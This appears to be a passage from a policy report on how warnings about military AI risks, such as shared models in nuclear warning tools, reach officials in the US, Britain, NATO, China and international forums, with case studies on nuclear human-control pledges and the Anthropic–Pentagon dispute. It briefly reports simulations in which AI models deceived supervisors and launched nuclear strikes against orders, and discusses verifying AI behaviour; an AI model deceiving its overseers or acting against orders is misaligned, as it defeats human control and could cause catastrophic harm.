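The next assessment is not due until about 2033, and by then the armed forces will have replaced their AI many times. Most of the act's other duties concern survival, such as planning how to supply people with food, water and power after a disaster and running an exercise to test those plans. These duties are worthwhile, but they do not require the Pentagon to change a warning system. Emergency planners who read about the alarm tools could prepare for the consequences but would have to ask another department to remove the cause.

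### Which channels require a reply

The table separates what the law or the department's rules require from what officials may choose to do. It leaves out proposals that Congress has not passed.

| Channel | Required response | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Net assessment, science advice and long-range intelligence | None | The warning stays on file |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Public report by 31 January 2027 | Congress has to ask for it |
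| Model-assessment team | Briefing after each completed stage | An unfinished stage triggers no briefing |
| Review of autonomous weapons | Approval before development and again before use, unless waived | The weapon waits |
| Notice of a waiver | None from Congress | The waiver stands |
| Operational testing of a major weapon | Director's report before full production | Production waits |
| GAO recommendation | Written statement to Congress within 180 days | GAO keeps it open |
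| Inspector general's recommendation | Comments from managers by a set date | The inspector general can report it to Congress |
| Urgent concern from an intelligence employee | Decision in 14 days and, if credible, referral in seven more | The employee can approach Congress |
| Global catastrophic risk assessment | Report every ten years | Congress has to ask for it |

Only the weapons review and operational testing stop anything by default, and neither is likely to cover the alarm tools, so the tools would stay in use while officials considered the analyst's concern, however long that took. Her best chance of a written answer is to persuade GAO or the inspector general to issue a recommendation based on her concern, which could take a year or two.

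Congress could shorten the wait for a decision on concerns about the few AI tools that feed nuclear warning systems. It could require a named official to accept or reject each concern in writing within 30 days, and to suspend the tool if the deadline passed. Warning centres would need a tested fallback, since a centre that suddenly lost its software might miss a real attack.

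## How concerns travel in other countries and between governments

A British analyst who found that two missile-warning tools ran on the same AI model could turn to the government's assessment of the worst things that could happen to the country, or to the Ministry of Defence's rules on AI. The Ministry's rules fit her problem better than the American rules do.

### Scoring a reasonable worst case

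The British government assesses national risks in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. The July 2026 register has 95 entries, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026). For each one, the responsible department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after setting aside highly unlikely extremes. It then scores the scenario:

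| Score | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Catastrophic | More than 25% |
| 4 | Significant | 5–25% |
| 3 | Moderate | 1–5% |
| 2 | Limited | 0.2–1% |
| 1 | Minor | Less than 0.2% |

The likelihood estimate covers the next two years for malicious threats, such as cyberattacks, and the next five years for other risks. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) explains that expert panels, each with an independent chair, review the results.

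These bands are much finer at the low end than those of US military planners, whose lowest band runs up to about 20%. The short window is a bigger problem than the bands. Suppose the chance that a shared flaw leads to disaster is 0.01% this year and grows by 30% a year as officers come to rely on the tools. The total chance is about 0.09% over five years, which gets the lowest score, but about 6% over twenty years, which would get a 4. An early version of the assessment looked 20 years ahead, according to the UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2*.

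The standard of evidence is also hard to meet for unprecedented risks. Internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) tells departments to base each worst case on material such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. There is no precedent for a war that AI helped to start, and little data on the risk. Precedent can also mislead. Before Covid-19, the government had based its pandemic scenario on influenza, and the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) notes that it had projected about 100 deaths from a new infectious disease.

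The committee concluded that the process failed to account for long-term risks and was biased against unlikely but severe ones. One member, who had joined hoping to examine extreme risks from new technologies such as AI, said in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) that thinking about risk had rarely extended more than two years ahead.

### Where AI appears in the register

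The entry closest to the analyst's concern is nuclear miscalculation, in which a state wrongly believes that an attack is imminent and launches a nuclear strike. The Cabinet Office's 2023 version, *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, describes a limited nuclear war between two other countries, followed by famine, migration and much higher food prices in Britain. It does not mention AI. Most of the preparations are for the aftermath, such as monitoring radiation and receiving refugees. Britain also promotes diplomacy and non-proliferation, but the entry gives officials no reason to ask what software the two countries' warning centres use.

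In 2026 the government put the likelihood of such a miscalculation at 1–5%. That implies at least 0.2% a year, close to the expert panel's 0.24% for a nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people, although the two events differ. The government rated the impact "significant", one step below the "catastrophic" rating it gave a failure of the water supply. This is probably because the scale measures harm to Britain and its interests. That makes sense for planning British emergency supplies, but it means a war that kills millions of people abroad can rank below a domestic emergency.

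The UK government keeps some of its assessments of attacks on Britain secret. The Cabinet Office withheld the score from its 2023 assessment, *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories*, which notes that a separate scenario covers nuclear attack.

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, includes AI among 26 "chronic" risks, meaning long-term challenges. It does not score their likelihood, on the grounds that probabilities are less useful for lasting, system-wide problems. The AI entry mentions military use only as a possible arms race. It links AI to emergencies such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not to nuclear miscalculation. An earlier official study, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, excluded military risks.

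The minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in February 2026 that the science department has an AI risk register that covers defence and loss of control. The register does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes false warnings of attack.

A newer rule could close part of the gap. Whenever departments update the main register, they must show how chronic risks such as AI could worsen each sudden emergency. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy comments on government response to Covid Inquiry module* called this interaction crucial. If officials apply the rule properly, whoever is responsible for the risk of nuclear miscalculation will have to consider AI in warning systems.

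### When a project team cannot accept the risk

The defence ministry's rules are in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2024), usually known as JSP 936. They apply to every defence project that includes AI, so they cover advisory tools as well as weapons. Each team must assess its project's "ethical risk", which includes reliability and physical harm, at the start and after any major change. The rating determines who has to approve the project:

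| Risk rating | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The service or other large organisation that runs the project |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The Second Permanent Secretary, a top civil servant, or in exceptional cases ministers |

If severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, the ministry must safely halt development or use until it can manage the risk. Staff must also withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable limits until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The American rules have no comparable duty for tools that only give advice.

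Two other provisions are directly relevant to the shared model. Teams must consider how connected AI systems could fail together, and each large defence organisation must have a way to capture risks arising from other AI projects. The second task falls to a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Each major organisation has appointed one, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*, and these officers must also consider Ministry of Defence-approved principles when they set up ways to escalate concerns. The organisations' boards send the Second Permanent Secretary an annual statement backed by auditable evidence.

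The British analyst would therefore know whom to approach, but the escalation rules set no deadline for answering her. The rating method could also keep her concern from reaching the Second Permanent Secretary. Teams rate the risk that remains if their safeguards work as intended, so a team might count the second warning tool as a safeguard without realising that it shares the first one's flaw, and rate the risk too low for it to be escalated that far.

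It is hard to tell how well the rules work in practice. In 2024 the ministry said they were in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that the ministry still buys AI through a process designed for hardware, and that JSP 936 requires monitoring only "at an appropriate rate". There seems to be no public record of the ministry stopping a project under the rules.

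### From NATO foresight to national budgets

NATO's foresight reports influence its defence planning indirectly. Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that prepares the alliance for future wars, uses its long-range analysis to describe the conditions in which NATO forces may have to fight. That work informs the political guidance that opens each planning cycle, which normally lasts four years. Planners then work out what forces the alliance needs, divide them into targets for each member and check progress. A member cannot veto its own targets if all the others agree on them.

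This process is better suited to fixing a shortage of air defences than a flaw in software. Someone would have to turn the analyst's concern into a military requirement, such as having two warning tools built on different models, and members would then have to pay for it. Much of the detail is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a sentence about AI in a foresight report led to a target or a purchase.

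NATO members can also raise a concern more quickly under Article 4 of the alliance's founding treaty, which lets any member that believes its security is under threat call for consultations. The allies can meet within days, but the analyst would first have to convince her own government to request the consultations. For less urgent problems, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has been developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which might eventually include a test for shared models.

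### What outsiders know about China

Chinese officials and experts discuss the dangers of military AI. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, the Chinese government warned that military uses of AI could worsen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and reported in 2024 that defence experts wrote openly about technical obstacles to military AI. This is evidence that they doubt the technology, though not necessarily that they worry about nuclear escalation.

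It is much less clear how such views reach decision-makers. Researchers at military academies and state think tanks write internal reports for officials, and leaders sometimes add instructions to these reports. Former officials also pass on ideas. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has taken part in a dialogue on AI and security that Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution began in 2019.

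Because the internal reports are mostly secret, outsiders cannot establish whether a particular warning about escalation reached the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, or changed a system. Published articles are an imperfect guide because writers work under censorship and may be writing partly for foreign readers. A lack of articles on a subject could mean that nobody is worried about it or that nobody is allowed to publish on it.

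### Sending a warning to a rival

Suppose a government learns that a rival's warning software may mistake tomorrow's military exercise for an attack. It needs a channel that can carry technical details to the right people overnight.

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, in a way that could risk nuclear war. The United States and China have no public equivalent. They do have military telephone links, but either side can decline a call, as China did in February 2023 when the US defence secretary called after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

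The US–China talks on AI could fill this gap because only two governments would have to agree. They held a first round in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) report that officials resumed the talks in May 2026 and suggest that crisis-management protocols have become a subject of discussion. They do not describe any protocol, so there is little evidence that the talks can already carry an urgent warning. An AI version of the 1971 agreement would be a useful goal, although each state would hesitate to reveal flaws in its own software.

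The larger forums mainly set norms. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain began in The Hague in 2023 and moved to Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Participants agree on voluntary principles, with no penalty for ignoring them. Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the summit's declaration, and the United States and China did not.

The summits' Global Commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in 2025. Garcia, one of its members, says the title refers to building legal and ethical compliance into a system from design to use in the field. She also notes that states have no shared framework for assessing the risks of military AI. Without one, two governments could exchange a warning and still disagree about how serious it was. The commission can propose such a framework but does not run a warning service.

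The UN General Assembly moves at a similar pace. In November 2024, 165 states voted in committee for a resolution on military AI and two voted against. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report back, which gives states a way to raise general concerns but not urgent ones. A year later, 115 states backed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia opposed it. Neither resolution is binding. The second vote shows that many states without nuclear weapons want limits on AI in nuclear command and control, but they do not own those systems.

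The talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons could produce binding law. A group of government experts has met since 2017 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but it decides by consensus, so a single state can block a result. Garcia lists two unresolved questions: what counts as meaningful human control, and how the laws of war apply to decision-support systems. The group's mandate led up to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Any new protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, and a protocol on autonomous weapons might not cover software that advises a warning officer.

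In July 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres again called for a ban on "killer robots". Supporters could take the negotiations to the General Assembly, where a two-thirds majority would be enough to adopt a treaty, but the major military powers might refuse to join it.

### Arms control without a way to inspect behaviour

Even willing governments would have trouble checking each other's AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare the problem with nuclear inspections. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement can show whether an advanced AI model will recommend or take a catastrophic step in a crisis.

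Fujimoto and Benz imagine two states that sign an agreement while each uses an AI model to help make decisions. In simulations, some models have deceived their supervisors and launched nuclear strikes against orders. If a model might do that, neither state can be sure that its own side will comply, or prove to the other that it will. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that no one could realistically enforce such an agreement today, and that AI researchers should help lead the work to make one possible.

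Fujimoto and Benz propose research on several tools. States might agree which parts of a system to open to inspection, such as its code, training data or logs, without revealing everything. Inspectors might monitor the computing power that armed forces use for AI, if experiments show that it correlates with the danger. Fujimoto and Benz also suggest that each state may want its adversary to keep humans in control, even if it distrusts those humans, because AI without human control could be worse.

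They acknowledge serious objections:

- Inspections may reveal weaknesses that an enemy can exploit.
- An agreement may upset a balance of power that was preventing war.
- Arms control does not remove the conflict of interests that makes states want weapons.
- The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal system of verification after decades of talks. Software is even easier to hide than a laboratory, and it changes faster.

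New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, which makes the political obstacles look worse. Fujimoto and Benz argue that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, and that states can at least proceed cautiously and keep talking.

Their reply does not fully answer the objections. Monitoring that relies on a limit on computing power could also miss dangerous systems, since Mistral-7B, a small model, took nuclear actions in Elbaum and Panter's simulations. It is unclear why AI researchers should lead. Physicists helped design nuclear inspections, but diplomats and military officers had to decide what each side would give up.

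States could promise to give notice of large exercises, which satellites can partly check, or to report false alarms. Neither promise regulates a model's behaviour or requires anyone to predict it, so the argument that no agreement is enforceable is also overstated. A state could still conceal a false alarm.

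## Case histories: when warnings were heeded and when they were not

A warning can reach the right official in time and still change nothing. Scholars have asked why since the 1960s, at first mostly by studying surprise attacks.

### Research on warning and response

American codebreakers read Japan's diplomatic messages for months before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In one message, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in which part of the harbour. Tokyo was also asking about other ports, so the request stood out less than it does today. In a 1962 book on the attack, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter called the useful clues "signals" and everything irrelevant or misleading "noise". She concluded that Washington had plenty of signals, but that nobody could easily pick them out until after the attack.

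The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. Leaders had often received a warning but discounted it because the evidence also fitted a harmless explanation. Reform cannot remove the problem, because a system that warns of real attacks sooner also gives more false alarms. In the spring of 1973, Israel carried out an expensive partial mobilisation after warnings that Egypt would attack, but no attack came. When similar signs appeared that autumn, Israel did not fully mobilise until the day Egypt and Syria attacked.

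Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, asked why officials accept some warnings and ignore others. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, summarised their findings from cases between Rwanda in 1994 and Crimea in 2014. Officials hear many warnings, usually with a request for money, and look for what the person giving each one stands to gain. The people who persuade them tend to know them personally, have a good record, share their broad political outlook and accept some professional risk.

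This research suggests five questions to ask about any warning:

- **Standing:** Does the recipient already trust the person who gives it?
- **Action:** Does it propose something the recipient could do now?
- **Timing:** Does it arrive when a decision is due anyway?
- **Cost:** What does the recipient give up by acting on it?
- **Penalty:** What happens to the person who gives the warning, especially if it proves false?

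Meyer also advises experts to state more precisely how likely a danger is. That is sensible for a civil war or an epidemic, but experts warning of a catastrophe from military AI can be much more precise about what to do than about how likely it is.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

The best example of a heeded warning about military AI is the pledge to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In 2019, however, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that new missiles would leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated system to order retaliation. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the idea. He strongly supported military AI but said that nuclear command and control was the one area that gave him pause.

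In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, asked the US government to say publicly that only human beings may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also asked the government to include this statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

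Much of that happened. In the October 2022 review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined a similar pledge that year. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, Congress stated in its annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires human action.

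It is hard to say how much of this the commission caused. It described human control as existing policy, so it was asking officials to write down what they already believed, and they might have done so without the commission.

The pledge also had limits from the start. The joint US–Chinese statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the American pledge also covers actions that inform that decision. Neither specifies how much a person must understand or check. Congress attached no penalty to its statement of policy, and the US–Chinese statement provides no way to verify compliance. In 2023 the State Department included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons in a draft declaration on military AI, then dropped it from the version that dozens of states endorsed.

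Putting the promise into practice has also been slow. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, quoted Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command and control. According to Futurism, a senior official said the Trump administration supported human control but gave no details.

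Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, argued that keeping people in control is not enough. People were in control throughout the false alarm about the Chinese ship, and they prepared to board it because they believed a chatbot's finding. Supporters of human control presumably have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, who distrusted his computer.

Campaigners now want much more. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) reported in *AI for peace* that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders meeting at the Vatican in July had warned that human control was eroding and urged world leaders to halt the arms races in AI and nuclear weapons. Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that a panel there included an OpenAI representative. The laureates have at least as much public standing as Schmidt's commission, but no single official could grant their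 request.

### How well people decide

A promise of human control is more useful if the humans decide well. Slovic and Lin (2026) argued in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could help start a nuclear war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information.

One blind spot is psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less about each life as the number at risk grows. Slovic and Lin (2020), in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, explained that we care a great deal about the first life at risk, but a threat to 88 people feels almost the same as a threat to 87. They recalled that in 1981 the negotiation expert Roger Fisher proposed implanting the nuclear launch code near a volunteer's heart, so that a president would have to kill one person before killing millions. Some people objected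 that the president might then never retaliate.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments in which 2,957 American adults read about an invented ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. They could continue the war or end it with a nuclear strike on a city. Half were told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and half that it would kill 2 million. When the story did not mention American troop losses, 13.8% supported the smaller strike and 14.8% supported the larger. When it projected 40,000 American deaths, support rose to 50% for the smaller strike and 35.9% for the larger.

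Later, everyone chose again from the same three options: the ground war, the smaller strike or the larger one. Of those who had first considered the smaller strike, 32.2% now chose one of the two strikes, compared with 40% of those who had first considered the larger one. With almost 1,500 people in each half, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Killing 100,000 people apparently seemed more acceptable to people who had just been asked about killing 2 million.

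Decision-support software that drafts a president's options also affects their order and what the president compares them with. A person could make the final choice, as the pledge requires, and still choose differently because of how a model arranged the options. The same article suggests that well-designed systems could reduce such errors.

The participants were members of the public answering a paid online survey. They had no advisers, no real lives were at stake, and no AI was involved, so the results do not show how often a president would make the same mistake. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* describes Slovic's case for eventually abolishing nuclear weapons.

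Psychic numbing may also weaken warnings. If 100 million deaths feel little worse than 100,000, raising the estimated death toll in a briefing will do little to persuade an official.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The AI company Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

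Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* why the company restricted the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and surveillance. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might prove vital one day, but that today's models were not reliable enough to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability, but it had not accepted. On surveillance, he argued that AI could combine data the government may legally buy, such as records of people's movements and web browsing, into a full picture of anyone's life. To his knowledge, neither restriction had slowed the armed forces' use of Claude.

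DW reported that the Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier deciding what the military could do. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the two sides might define "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. That could explain why the Pentagon would disclaim both uses but not accept a contract prohibiting them.

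Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael added the practical worry that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael took this as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood. Commanders do need to know whether their tools will keep working, and Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, similarly argued that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

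Anthropic refused the new terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which led to two court cases.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
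|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law with a narrow definition of risk | A 2018 law with a broader definition |
| Was Anthropic a risk under that law? | No | Yes, even if its intentions were good |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the notice fair? | No, Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Yes, it could respond afterwards |
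| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The two decisions on whether Anthropic was a risk can both stand because they apply different laws. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the law it applied. But the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. The government had also kept negotiating with the company after calling it a danger. The appeals majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version of its models through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

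On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

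### Suppliers as a source of warnings

Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so the rulings do not show whether Anthropic's warning was right. At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools was a reason to see them as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei had cited much the same unpredictability in arguing against autonomous weapons. But every supplier's models are unpredictable, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals.

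A supplier knows things about its model that a buyer does not, because it trained the model and has seen it fail in tests. It knows much less about how the armed forces use the model. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude or technically enforce its restrictions. Anthropic could therefore warn about Claude's general weaknesses but not about particular errors in use.

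Officials also have reason to ask what a company gains from a warning. Anthropic markets itself partly on safety, so a public stand could help its business. But the company risked an agreement worth up to $200 million, which makes its warning more credible than one made with nothing at stake.

The harsh response may discourage other suppliers. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. The Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026) reported that in early May the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies for classified work, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Some OpenAI and Google employees had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so people there shared at least some of its concerns. Even if Anthropic wins every appeal, the Pentagon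 can still choose a supplier that raises no objections.

Anthropic both gave a warning and refused to supply a service, and the courts disagreed about which one the Pentagon was responding to. Congress could help by treating the two separately, protecting a company that reports a weakness in its model while leaving the Pentagon free to reject the company's terms. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would require some such reports, and a company can defend a legally required report more easily than a voluntary objection.

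### A commander's caution

Special Operations Command head Admiral Frank Bradley told a conference in Florida in May 2026 that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI in lethal operations. He said he could imagine AI choosing targets, but that people would first need confidence that it would direct violence only where they intended. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) contrasted his remarks with Hegseth's push for rapid adoption. A few weeks earlier, Hegseth had told Congress that the department was "AI-first with everything we do".

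The headline somewhat overstates the number of dissenters. Bradley's senior enlisted adviser and his head of acquisition spoke mainly about using AI for routine work, and the latter said it should enhance operators' judgement, not replace it. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations, said that during the Iran war AI tools had rewritten top-secret intelligence at a lower classification within seconds, so that his troops could share it with drone operators.

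An unnamed Pentagon official, asked about Bradley's comments, said the aim was to help troops find and strike targets faster, which did not answer Bradley's point about confidence. The false report about the Chinese ship came from Bradley's own command that spring, but there is no public evidence that he knew about it when he spoke.

There is also no public record that his remarks changed a policy, though a commander can tighten checks in his own units without announcing it. By September more than half of the Pentagon's staff had used GenAI.mil. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told AP that the US military is more cautious with new technology than the public thinks, because commanders want to avoid hitting the wrong targets.

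An officer who wants to go further takes a risk. Meyer recalls Captain Brett Crozier, whom the Navy removed from command of an aircraft carrier in 2020 after he sent too many people a warning about Covid-19 on board.

### Comparing the cases

| | Nuclear pledge | Anthropic's restrictions | Bradley's remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | High | High on technology, low on politics | High |
| Proposed action | A sentence in a policy review | Two exclusions in a contract | None |
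| Timing | Before the review | As the Pentagon was removing such limits | As the Pentagon was speeding up adoption |
| Cost to the recipient | Almost none | Disputed | Unclear |
| Penalty | None | Lost business and a security designation | None known |
| Result | Adopted | Rejected | No known change |

Standing by itself does not explain the results, since Bradley had plenty of it. Anthropic made a specific proposal, but that was not enough. The pledge had every advantage, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most. My best guess is cost, but three cases are too few to test five factors.

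Choosing cases from disasters can also make officials seem less responsive to warnings than they are. Suppose officials receive ten sound warnings. They act on eight and prevent the harm, but ignore the other two, which end in disaster. Inquiries into the two disasters will both find an ignored warning, and people who read only those inquiries may conclude that officials never listen.

If officials also acted on 30 of the 90 unsound warnings, historians would find 38 cases in which officials acted and nothing happened, and could not easily pick out the eight in which the warning was sound. The nuclear pledge has this problem because no machine had launched a nuclear weapon before the pledge, and none has since.

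Hindsight distorts the record further. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical event had ended rated that outcome as more likely than people who did not, and mostly did not notice that knowing it had influenced them. Amodei's statement will look prophetic if a drone swarm starts a war in 2035 and may look like marketing if none does, but neither outcome would settle whether his advice was reasonable in 2026.

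A better test would record warnings when people give them and track what happens to every one. GAO already does this with its own recommendations, and agencies usually carry out 70% to 80% of them within four years. That rate is far higher than famous disasters would suggest, although most of these recommendations are specific, affordable and unrelated to catastrophe.

### The cost of too many warnings

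Unnecessary warnings can also do harm. *Efficient Warnings* (Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2019) describes how US warning rules spread from serious hazards to minor ones. In 1977 Congress required a warning on products containing the sweetener saccharin, which posed minimal danger. It repealed the rule in 2000. Meyer notes that many people remembered criticism of Britain for overreacting to swine flu in 2009, and that this may have made officials slower to respond to Covid-19.

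Warnings about AI and nuclear war could lose their force in the same way. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, partly because of AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that the clock stood at 12 minutes to midnight after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It has shown 100 seconds or less since 2020, so an official learns little from another small move.

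Delay can also cost lives. Suppose a targeting tool would prevent 200 civilian deaths a year in a continuing war by misidentifying fewer buildings, and a warning leads to a two-year review. The delay costs 400 lives. If the review also makes a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people less likely, it saves more lives than it costs only if it lowers the chance by more than

400 / 100,000,000 = 0.000004

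or four in a million. Nobody can measure a change that small. For a tool that plans supply convoys, even four in a million seems too much to expect from a review. For one that tells a warning centre whether missiles are coming, it seems quite plausible, so a long review is much easier to justify there.
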